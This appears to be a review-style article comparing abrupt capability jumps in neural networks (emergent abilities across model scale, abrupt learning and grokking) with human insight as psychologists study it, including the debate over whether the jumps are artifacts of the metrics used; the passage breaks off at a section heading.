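# Sudden capability jumps in neural networks compared with human insight

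## What insight, emergence and abrupt learning mean

Neural networks acquire abilities by training on examples, but not always at an even pace. Some networks perform at chance level for most of their training and then master a task quickly. In other cases, small language models fail at a task while larger models of the same design succeed. These jumps look a little like human insight, in which a person who has been stuck on a problem suddenly sees the answer. How similar they are depends on what psychologists mean by insight and on what exactly changes when a network's performance jumps.

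### The marks of insight

Psychologists have long used puzzles such as how to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from every other. A solver who assumes the ground is flat will fail, because no flat arrangement works. The answer is to plant three trees around the foot of a small hill and the fourth on top. The solver gets there by dropping the assumption that the ground is flat, while the task itself stays the same.

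Researchers have no single agreed definition of insight, but *Deconstructing Insight* (Sandkühler and Bhattacharya, 2008) describes features that most of them accept. The solver often reaches an impasse, stuck on an unsuitable version of the problem. Restructuring replaces that version with a better one and brings a deeper understanding. The solution seems to come without warning, with an "aha" feeling.

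The idea of restructuring goes back to the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century, who studied how the mind organises what it perceives into wholes. In *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight*, Vitello and Salvi (2023) retell Köhler's observation of a chimpanzee that could not reach some bananas until it used the crates in its cage as building blocks and climbed them. The Gestalt psychologists likened restructuring to the reversal of an ambiguous figure, such as a line drawing of a cube whose front face suddenly becomes its back as the mind reorganises the same lines.

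These marks belong to different levels. Being stuck shows in behaviour as a stretch of time without progress, though people also feel it. Restructuring concerns the solver's representation of the problem. Researchers can't observe it directly in people, so they infer it from where solvers look, which parts of a problem they rate as important, or which moves they try. The aha is an experience, and psychologists learn about it by asking solvers. Suddenness is harder to place, because the word can describe either performance (wrong answers, then right ones) or the solver's impression that the answer came from nowhere.

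Any of the marks of insight can occur without the others. *The Penny Drops*, a paper on cryptic crosswords, reviews a study in which people thought aloud while solving word riddles. Of the 218 solutions they attributed to insight, 171 came almost at once, after 7.1 seconds on average, which leaves little time for an impasse. Sandkühler and Bhattacharya had people rate both suddenness and restructuring after each riddle, and the two ratings were negatively correlated (−0.39 on average). People reported high suddenness and little restructuring for 55.6% of the correct solutions they found without a hint, and a lot of both for only 23.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that restructuring happens automatically, outside awareness. But their timing data show that the quickest solutions felt the most sudden and involved the least restructuring, so many of them may simply have been easy.

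A newer experiment suggests that an aha on its own is weak evidence of restructuring. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four puzzles with matchsticks and coins and asked for the first move that came to mind. If the aha marks restructuring, it should be strongest in students who began with a wrong move and recovered. Instead, students gave the highest aha ratings to problems on which their first move was already right. Wiley and Miller acknowledge that students may have restructured a problem before they reported any move. Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck (2026), in *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, treat the felt experience and the restructuring as two components of insight, and they note disputes over whether restructuring is necessary and whether an impasse is.

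Relying on self-report causes a further problem when subjects cannot report their experience. Shupe (2024) argues in *The irreconcilability of insight* that because animal researchers cannot ask their subjects about an aha experience, they look instead for solutions that associative learning cannot explain, and so study a different phenomenon under the same name. Researchers who describe insight in neural networks risk doing the same.

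### How psychologists measure suddenness

The classic method uses the terms of the children's game in which a searcher gets "warmer" or "colder". In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) had people mark how close they felt to a solution on a three-centimetre line from cold to hot every 15 seconds. In the first experiment, 26 volunteers worked on five insight puzzles and five multistep problems, such as moving a stack of discs between pegs under fixed rules, and 19 of them produced usable ratings. The second experiment replaced the multistep problems with school algebra, and 39 of 73 students produced usable ratings.

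For each person, Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked the correctly solved problems by how much warmth rose between the first rating and the last one before the answer. They then correlated this ranking with the type of problem. The correlation would be 0 if the rise were unrelated to type, and 1 if warmth rose more on every non-insight problem than on every insight problem. It averaged .23 in the first experiment and .32 in the second, or .26 and .35 when the rise was measured per unit of time. Warmth therefore rose more gradually on non-insight problems, but the difference was modest and the two types overlapped a good deal. Students could also predict, to some extent, which algebra problems they would solve (a correlation of .40), but could hardly predict which insight puzzles they would solve (.08).

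Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no well-defined criterion for calling a puzzle an insight problem, and they proposed using the warmth pattern itself as the definition. Labelling the puzzle is also a weak method because one person may solve it suddenly and another gradually. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles...*, instead sorted solutions by whether the solver afterwards reported an aha. They gave 36 adults 90 German riddles each. Every riddle showed three words and asked for a fourth that forms a compound with each of them. For *power*, *shoe* and *radish*, the answer is *horse*. People had up to 30 seconds of solving time per riddle and rated their warmth from 0 to 4 every five or six seconds.

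Over the last three ratings before a solution, warmth rose by 2.59 points when people reported an aha and by 1.43 when they did not. That is a large gap on a five-point scale, but it rests on few riddles, about eleven per person with an aha and four without, because only solutions that took at least three ratings counted. When solving took exactly four ratings, the warmth curves with and without an aha overlapped. Kizilirmak and colleagues also could not tell whether warmth stays flat until a final jump or rises slightly beforehand. A study of magic tricks by Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence...*, found no difference in warmth between tricks that people worked out with and without insight. The two studies defined insight differently. Hedne and her co-authors asked only whether the solution had appeared out of nowhere, and people said yes for 29%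 of solutions. In the riddle study, the description of an aha also included certainty, ease and pleasure, and people reported one for 76% of correct solutions.

Solvers may know more than their feelings of warmth reveal, so researchers also test their knowledge with speed-accuracy decomposition. They let people finish some items at their own pace and interrupt others with a signal that demands an immediate answer. If knowledge of the solution builds up gradually, the interrupted guesses should beat chance, and by a wider margin the later the signal comes. If it arrives all at once, guesses made before that moment should be no better than chance. Some people will happen to finish just before the signal, so the analysis models solving and guessing as a race and estimates how accurate the guesses were on their own. Kounios, Montgomery and Smith (1994), in *Semantic memory and the granularity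 of semantic relations*, had used the technique to test whether people reach their final accuracy in one all-or-none step when they judge how things are related. Smith and Kounios (1996), in *Sudden Insight*, applied it to anagrams. In two experiments they found little or no partial information, whereas every earlier study with the technique had found some.

This is the best behavioural evidence that a solution can arrive all at once, but it does not settle what happens beforehand. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* (2023) describes an experiment by Novick and Sherman in which people saw anagrams too briefly to solve them. The longer they saw an anagram, the better they could tell whether it was solvable. The two results are compatible if people's sense that an answer exists can grow before they find the answer.

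### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large calculation that turns an input into an output. Its adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, start out random. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, programmers specify only the general procedure by which a language model learns from data, and do not program in facts such as "apples grow on trees".

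That procedure is a loop. The network processes a batch of examples, and the training program computes the loss, a number for how wrong the outputs were. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and a training run may repeat the step millions of times. Researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and can test them afterwards. They can also repeat a run with a different random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, to see whether an event recurs.

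Language models learn by predicting text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Most current language models are transformers, in which the calculation at each position can draw on information from earlier tokens, with weights that set how much each one counts.

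Bigger models trained on more text predict better, and scaling laws describe by how much. In a common form,

loss = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, L₀ is a floor that no amount of it can break through, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. Each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the part above the floor by the same factor. The curve is smooth, and researchers can extend it to models that do not exist yet. Performance on a particular task can be far choppier, as CSET notes. There is no contradiction in that, because the loss averages over an enormous variety of predictions and one task may contribute almost nothing to it.

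### Three horizontal axes

A graph with a jump in it always has something along the bottom, and in this subject it can be any of three things.

The graph's horizontal axis can be model scale. Each point is then a separately trained network, so the graph compares different networks, as one might compare different people of different ages. The word "emergence" is mostly used for this kind of comparison. In the study of complex systems, it has an older, broader meaning, which is behaviour of a whole that is hard to foresee from its parts. Everything a trained network can do is emergent in that sense. Since 2022, machine-learning researchers have also used "emergent ability" more narrowly, for an ability that large models have, small models lack, and extrapolation from the small models would not have predicted.

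Abrupt learning is a long plateau followed by rapid improvement on a graph of performance against training time. Such a graph follows one network from checkpoint to checkpoint as its weights change. One much-studied case is the formation of induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that came next then will come next again.

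The axis can also be time spent on one problem. The network's weights stay fixed while it works on a single input, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its predictions may still improve as the text it is working with grows, which researchers call in-context learning, but it keeps nothing once that text is gone. The experiments with warmth ratings and anagrams all use this axis. They follow a person for seconds or minutes on one puzzle, which is far too short to compare with a training run over billions of words.

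### Jumps, steep rises and phase transitions

A curve can look like a step merely because the measurements lie too far apart. Take the S-shaped curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where p is the share of correct answers, x₀ is the midpoint of the rise and k sets the steepness. However large k is, the curve has no break in it. It climbs from 10% to 90% over a distance of 4.4/k, and anyone who samples at wider intervals will catch at most one point on that slope and will probably draw a cliff. Warmth ratings 15 seconds apart have this limitation, and so do checkpoints thousands of steps apart and families of models in which each member is several times the size of the last.

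Statistical methods can also make the opposite error and make a sudden change look gradual. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* analyses the eye movements of 61 people who had to correct a false equation in Roman numerals by moving one matchstick. Solvers began to look markedly more at the plus sign, which was the key to the solution, in the last tenth of their solving time. A conventional analysis of variance, which fits a smooth trend to the whole period, showed the rise starting earlier, while a method that searches for a break in the trend placed the change near the end. Some shifts are gradual, however. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2021) found in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* that attention to the crucial elements often grew before the solution came, and that the earlier it grew, the less sudden the solution felt.

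Physics has a stricter notion of abrupt change, the phase transition. For example, a piece of iron small enough to be magnetised in one direction throughout loses its magnetism when heated past about 770 °C. Temperature here is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies. The order parameter is a number that summarises how the whole system is organised. Here it is the magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms' own small magnets line up. An attractor is a state to which the system returns after a slight disturbance. The iron has one attractor above 770 °C, with no overall alignment, and two below it, with the atoms aligned one way or the opposite way. The change is qualitative because a small change in temperature near that point alters which states are possible.

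As the iron cools, its magnetisation grows from zero, very steeply at first but without a jump. It can jump if the iron is kept cool and a magnetic field, a second control parameter, is applied against the magnetisation. As the field strengthens, almost nothing happens until the old alignment stops being an attractor, and then the magnetisation flips. Before such a flip, a system often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is the basis of early warning signals. Phase transitions and jumps in a graph can therefore each occur without the other. The sharp corner in the magnetisation curve at 770 °C is an idealisation that holds for an infinite number of atoms; in a finite piece of iron it is slightly rounded.

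The notion needs some care when applied to networks. Model size can serve as a control parameter because researchers choose it, though from only a handful of values. Training time is a doubtful candidate because a network still in training has not settled into any state, and moving quickly between two states is different from a sudden change in which states are stable.

What a jump could have in common with insight depends on whether it occurs across model scale, during training or while working on one problem. A jump across model scale could share the sudden improvement in performance, and the larger network might represent the task differently from the smaller one, but each point on the curve is a different network, so no single network gets stuck and then solves the task. During training, a single network can plateau and then improve abruptly, reorganising its weights along the way. Researchers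 can inspect checkpoints from before and after the jump, which psychologists cannot do with a person's mind. A model working on one problem is the closest match to a person solving a puzzle. A language model can pursue a bad approach, abandon it and even write "aha", but people's reports of an aha turned out to be poor evidence of restructuring, and there is no obvious reason to trust a model's more.

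## The view that abilities appear at a threshold of scale

Some researchers hold that the jumps in ability between smaller and larger models are real thresholds. In their view, a language model below a certain size lacks an ability, and a large enough model trained in much the same way has it.

The idea goes back to Anderson's (1972) physics essay *More Is Different*, which accepts that everything in nature obeys the same basic laws but denies that anyone could start from those laws and work out the rest of science. Anderson argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that extrapolating from a few particles will not reveal them. One of his examples is a series of increasingly large molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed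 phosphorus trifluoride doing it at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never does it, so it stays left-handed or right-handed permanently.

A difference of degree has become a difference of kind, but there is no jump at any point in the series. Anderson described transitions as mathematically sharp only in the limit of very large systems. So "more is different" does not by itself imply that the difference appears suddenly.

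Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, applied the slogan to AI and kept this distinction. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes. A chain reaction in uranium starts sharply because it needs a critical mass, whereas labour specialises gradually as a population grows. One of his AI examples is translation by GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters, although nobody had trained it specifically to translate from a few examples. In an appendix, *More Is Different in Other Domains*, he argued that emergence is so common in the sciences, especially biology, that machine-learning researchers should expect it by default.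 This argument supports expecting surprises from larger models, but the surprises need not be sudden.

The best-known numbers come from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. The paper compares the contrast between these jumps and smooth scaling laws to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day, but this does not explain the jumps. No GPT-3 model has between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the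 results don't show how steeply accuracy rose between those sizes.

### The 2022 definition and its evidence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the view its standard form. They introduced the narrow sense of "emergent ability" and inferred that such an ability is unpredictable because it is absent in smaller models. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. They measured scale mainly in FLOPs, the number of elementary calculations that training takes, and gathered their cases from results other groups had already published.

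Many of these cases use few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples and a new problem into the model's input without changing any weights. On one test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOPs for GPT-3 and 10²³ for LaMDA, so the threshold for the same task differed between model families.

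The arithmetic test belongs to BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers from many institutions. In another BIG-bench task, a model must turn words written in the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters scored near chance, and larger ones did much better. The phonetic task gives credit for partly correct answers, so all-or-nothing marking cannot be the whole explanation for the jump. Even so, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on this task and five others was already falling with scale among the models that scored near chance. The objection that jumps come from measurement starts from this finding.

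Whether a technique works can also depend on scale. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples include intermediate steps, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only at about 10²³ training FLOPs, so tests on small models alone would have given good reason to abandon it. Instruction fine-tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as requests, hurt performance in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only in much larger ones.

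The thresholds that Wei and colleagues list are far apart:

| Ability | Model family | Training FLOPs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Chain of thought on word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
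| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The last row is probably the best argument for the view. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test of word meaning when it saw one solved example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design, which reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model that reads in both. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the one-directional design at a larger size, so more scale was enough without the change they had proposed.

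The threshold for an ability can also differ between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Another group soon made instruction following work in a model with 11 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues therefore did not treat the threshold as a fixed property of an ability. The defensible claim is that for a given design, data and training method, there may be a size below which the ability does not appear.

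A threshold size is plausible because each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If a task needs a series of steps, each depending on the one before, a network with too few layers cannot complete them in one pass. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage. The result shows that a true threshold is possible, but not that lack of depth explains the failures of GPT-3 or LaMDA. A model can also avoid the limit by writing out intermediate steps, which spreads the computation over many passes.

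### How BIG-bench scored a breakthrough

The BIG-bench researchers wanted to compare the shapes of many curves, and devised two scores for the purpose. Line up the models from smallest to largest, take the difference between the best and worst scores on a task, and call it the total rise. (It counts as negative if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst.) Then

breakthroughness = total rise / median step

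linearity = total rise / root-mean-square step

where a step is the change in score from one model to the next. The root-mean-square step is an average that gives extra weight to large changes, while the median ignores how large the biggest change is. A sudden jump therefore lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The scores rise by 85 points in total, in steps of 5, 10 and 70. Breakthroughness is 85/10, or 8.5, and linearity is about 2.1. If the scores had risen from 5% to 90% in three equal steps, both measures would be 3.

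Tasks with high breakthroughness included identifying figures of speech, naming chemical elements from the periodic table, and arithmetic with a modified rule. An obvious weakness of the score is that if most models perform almost exactly at zero, the median step is tiny, so even a modest final rise produces a very high score. The score also depends on which model sizes the researchers happened to train, and it does not test whether anyone could have predicted the rise.

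These results are now dated. Berti and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 96.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions, and that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on doctoral-level science questions. Models have improved a good deal since then, and three-digit addition no longer distinguishes them. The old curves are still useful as evidence of how abilities appear.

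### Phase transitions and "aha" moments

Wei and colleagues called the change at the threshold a phase transition. The term is appealing because a curve that stays flat and then climbs looks like one, and because in physics the behavior of a large system can be hard to predict from a small one, such as a handful of water molecules, which cannot freeze.

The analogy with phase transitions in physics is weaker than it looks. McKenzie (2025), a physicist sympathetic to the idea, points out in the review *Emergence* that researchers have not agreed on a quantity that changes discontinuously in language models, as an order parameter can in matter. Even in physics, showing that a transition lies behind the data takes careful analysis of systems of several finite sizes. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, adds that water freezes because the temperature falls, not because molecules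 are added, although a large number of molecules is a precondition.

If Havlík is right, the steep curves of accuracy against model size in the 2022 graphs do not show a close analogy with physical transitions. In a physical transition, a larger system changes more sharply as some other quantity varies. The corresponding test would vary, say, the mix of training data and check whether the change is sharper in larger models.

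Comparisons with human insight are rare in this literature. Wei and colleagues briefly mention "aha" moments like those researchers have described in language acquisition, but they are discussing work that varied how often a pattern occurred in the training data while keeping model size and training computation fixed. Havlík describes grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later in training begins to get new ones right, as a passage from memorisation to understanding. Neither comparison concerns a jump from one model size to another.

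Greater scale may also be the wrong counterpart of insight. McKenzie reports that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell distinguish emergent capabilities, which they grant to language models, from emergent intelligence, which involves using capabilities ever more efficiently, or doing "more with less". A person who solves the four-tree puzzle does so without gaining brain cells, whereas a larger model that succeeds where a smaller one failed has more parameters and usually more training computation.

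### Are the abilities just in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues (2024) accepted that performance rises with scale but argued that most of the supposed abilities are in-context learning, together with memory and knowledge of language. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) builds on this work, in which Tayyar Madabushi also took part. It illustrates in-context learning with the input "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model continues with 12 because the examples imply adding the two numbers and then one more. The model has inferred the task from its input, which may be less impressive than an independent ability to reason.

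To separate the two, Lu and colleagues tested models with and without solved examples in the input. They also compared base models, trained only to predict text, with models that had received instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may include tasks similar to the test tasks, in which case a tuned model's success is weak evidence of what scale alone produced. The study covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) in about 1,000 experiments.

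Without examples in the input, the models did little better than guessing on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were a quiz on Hindu mythology, which a model can pass from memory, and a grammar test with nonsense words, which requires linguistic knowledge. Instruction-tuned models could solve some tasks without examples, but these overlapped heavily with the ones base models solved when given examples. Lu and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning even when a request contains no examples. In their view, in-context learning grows more powerful with scale, and a model can solve a task once its in-context learning is powerful enough.

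The overlap is suggestive, but two different mechanisms could succeed on the same easy tasks. Berti and colleagues object that later models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 far outperform those in the study. This weakens any claim about the limits of language models today, but it leaves open what caused the jumps in the older models, since the later ones had much more training after the text-prediction stage.

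A more basic reply is that networks have to acquire in-context learning, since a network with random weights cannot do it. Bonial and colleagues cite work by Niu and colleagues, who found that in-context learning strengthens with both training and model size in Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. Wei and colleagues had also defined their main group of abilities as performance under few-shot prompting, so in-context learning was already part of the phenomenon. Lu and colleagues have therefore simplified the problem by reducing many apparent abilities to one, but they have not shown that this ability grows smoothly or explained why particular tasks become solvable when they do.

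### What "emergent" now covers

The 2022 definition is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly past a threshold of size or computation, then reports the objection that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. Other definitions are also in use. Havlík lists several from a review by Rogers and Luccioni: a property for which nobody explicitly trained the model, a property that the model learned from its training data, and a change that is sharp and unpredictable. McKenzie requires only that the whole have a novel property, one that its parts lack, and leaves open whether suddenness is necessary. Berti and colleagues describe a study of several thousand public models that found no sharp transitions on twelve benchmarks and called what it did find "gradual emergent abilities", a term that contradicts the 2022 definition.

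Havlík objects to tying the word "emergent" to model size. If engineers had only ever built large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, so no ability would count as emergent. Yet the same abilities would have arisen inside the networks by the same process.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose proposal Berti and colleagues adopt as their standard, instead define emergence by the network's internal workings. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers can find a simpler description of those workings that predicts the behaviour without reference to individual weights, much as pressure and temperature let a physicist predict how a gas will behave without following its molecules. Their criterion is strict because language models learn from human text, which is already full of structure, so an impressive performance may owe more to the data than to any reorganisation within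 the model. This definition is the closest to restructuring in psychology, since it concerns how the system represents a task. Researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

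## The view that the jumps come from the way performance is measured

Most of the jumps that Wei and colleagues catalogued come from tests that mark each answer right or wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this kind of marking can produce a jump by itself, even when models improve steadily with size. They define emergent abilities as sharp, unpredictable changes and attribute both properties mainly to the metric, the rule researchers use to turn a model's outputs into a score.

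### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss per token on a task falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows:

loss = (N / c)^α

where c and α are constants and α is negative. Since the loss on a token is −log *p*, the model gives the right token a probability of

p = e^(−loss)

and *p* rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the test awards a point only if every token is right, a rule called exact match. If the chance of getting one token right does not depend on the others, then

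accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

On a ten-token answer, a model with a *p* of 0.5 scores about 0.1%, one with 0.9 scores 35%, and one with 0.99 scores 90%. If the tokens are single digits, the first model is already far better than random guessing, which gets one digit in ten right, but its score makes it look unable to do the task at all.

The following table describes an imaginary family in which each model has half the loss of the one before.

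| Loss per token | Chance of getting a token right | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 0.2 | 78% |

As a model gets better at predicting each token, the number of wrong tokens falls from the start, while the chance of getting every token right stays near zero and then climbs. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that chance as if tokens were independent, which they acknowledge is only an approximation.

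Small tests exaggerate the effect. A test with 100 questions cannot show an accuracy between zero and 1%. A model whose true accuracy is 0.1% would score zero on it about 90% of the time, but would get about ten questions right on a test with 10,000. Gaps in size between the larger models also make a rise look steeper. In March 2023, outside researchers could query GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last step was a 26-fold increase.

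The formula does not explain why GPT-3 improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general. Its accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Whatever the length of the answer, the formula implies that the loss per token on these problems fell about elevenfold while the number of parameters grew about thirteenfold. That change may have been smooth, but loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly.

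### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. The improvement became smooth when the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an output into the right answer. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

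This is good evidence that the small models' ability was not zero. The claim of smoothness is weaker, since it rests on four model sizes. Edit distance also doesn't reliably measure how close an answer is to the correct number. The sum of 2,417 and 3,585 is 6,002. A model that answers 5,992 has three digits wrong but is only 10 off, while one that answers 6,902 has one digit wrong but is 900 off. A model's score can also improve before it can add, because it has learned how long the answer should be or what its first digit probably is.

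For other model families, the researchers used published BIG-bench results. With a score similar to breakthroughness, they found possible emergent abilities under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which awards a point if the model gives the right option its highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, because a metric used on more tasks has more chances to show a jump.

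A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where the models' multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

Partial credit does not always have this smoothing effect. BLEU, the translation score in Steinhardt's GPT-3 example, compares runs of one to four words with a reference text and multiplies the results. If no run of four matches, the score is zero. Wei and colleagues also used BLEU for the phonetic spelling task, so the jump there could still be partly due to the metric.

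Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire this ability suddenly. They produced a similar apparent jump in transformers that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when every character in a set was right.

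The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how often this has happened with language models. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

### When only complete success counts

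A metric that gives no partial credit is the right one for some purposes, such as banking, where a sum with one wrong digit is useless. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, makes this case with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under another metric, but denies that this makes all emergent abilities a mirage. Reasoning often takes several steps, and one mistake can ruin the rest, so a sharp rise in fully correct answers matters.

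*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same mathematics to ask how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the whole task must succeed with probability *s*, the longest feasible task has

H = log s / log p

steps. For an even chance of success, H is between six and seven steps when *p* is 0.9, about 69 when it is 0.99, and about 693 when it is 0.999. Small gains in accuracy per step thus become large gains in the length of task. The paper also points out that models' accuracy per step is not constant over a long task and that they can correct their own mistakes, so real performance may be worse or better than the formula predicts.

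Barak's more important point is that researchers could predict a larger model's loss accurately and still not know which new tasks it will solve. They can extrapolate the athlete's progress because they know to measure height, but for a complicated task, especially one that needs several different skills at once, they may not know which components to measure until some model has solved it.

This reply changes the question more than it contradicts Schaeffer and colleagues. A company or a regulator has good reason to care about the point at which a model completes a task reliably. But the athlete's body did not suddenly change when they cleared the bar, and an all-or-nothing score gives no more reason to think that a network did. Schaeffer and colleagues also concede that the best metric may depend on what people value, and they knew of no study on whether human judgments of quality have thresholds.

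### The trouble with multiple choice

The formula p^L explains little about jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter. The model gets no credit for a question until it ranks the right option first, and then it gets full credit. But accuracy is an average over many questions. If this switch happens at different model sizes for different questions, the average climbs gradually. The average jumps only if many questions switch at around the same size, and the metric alone does not explain why they would.

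A follow-up by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined why these scores are hard to predict. It covered five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the researchers measured how closely a model's score tracked the computation spent on training, and they repeated this at each stage in the calculation of accuracy:

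1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm to an ordinary probability.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that those of the listed options add up to 1.
4. Award a point if the right option comes out highest.

On a set of difficult school science questions, scores at the first stage had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% after the third stage, and the fourth reduced the correlations further. The correlations start to weaken when the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. To predict accuracy, a forecaster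 therefore has to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale. For a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude.

Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore predictability. The 2023 paper had said that continuous metrics reveal "smooth, continuous, predictable" improvement, but a score can change in small steps and still be difficult to forecast.

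### A threshold in loss

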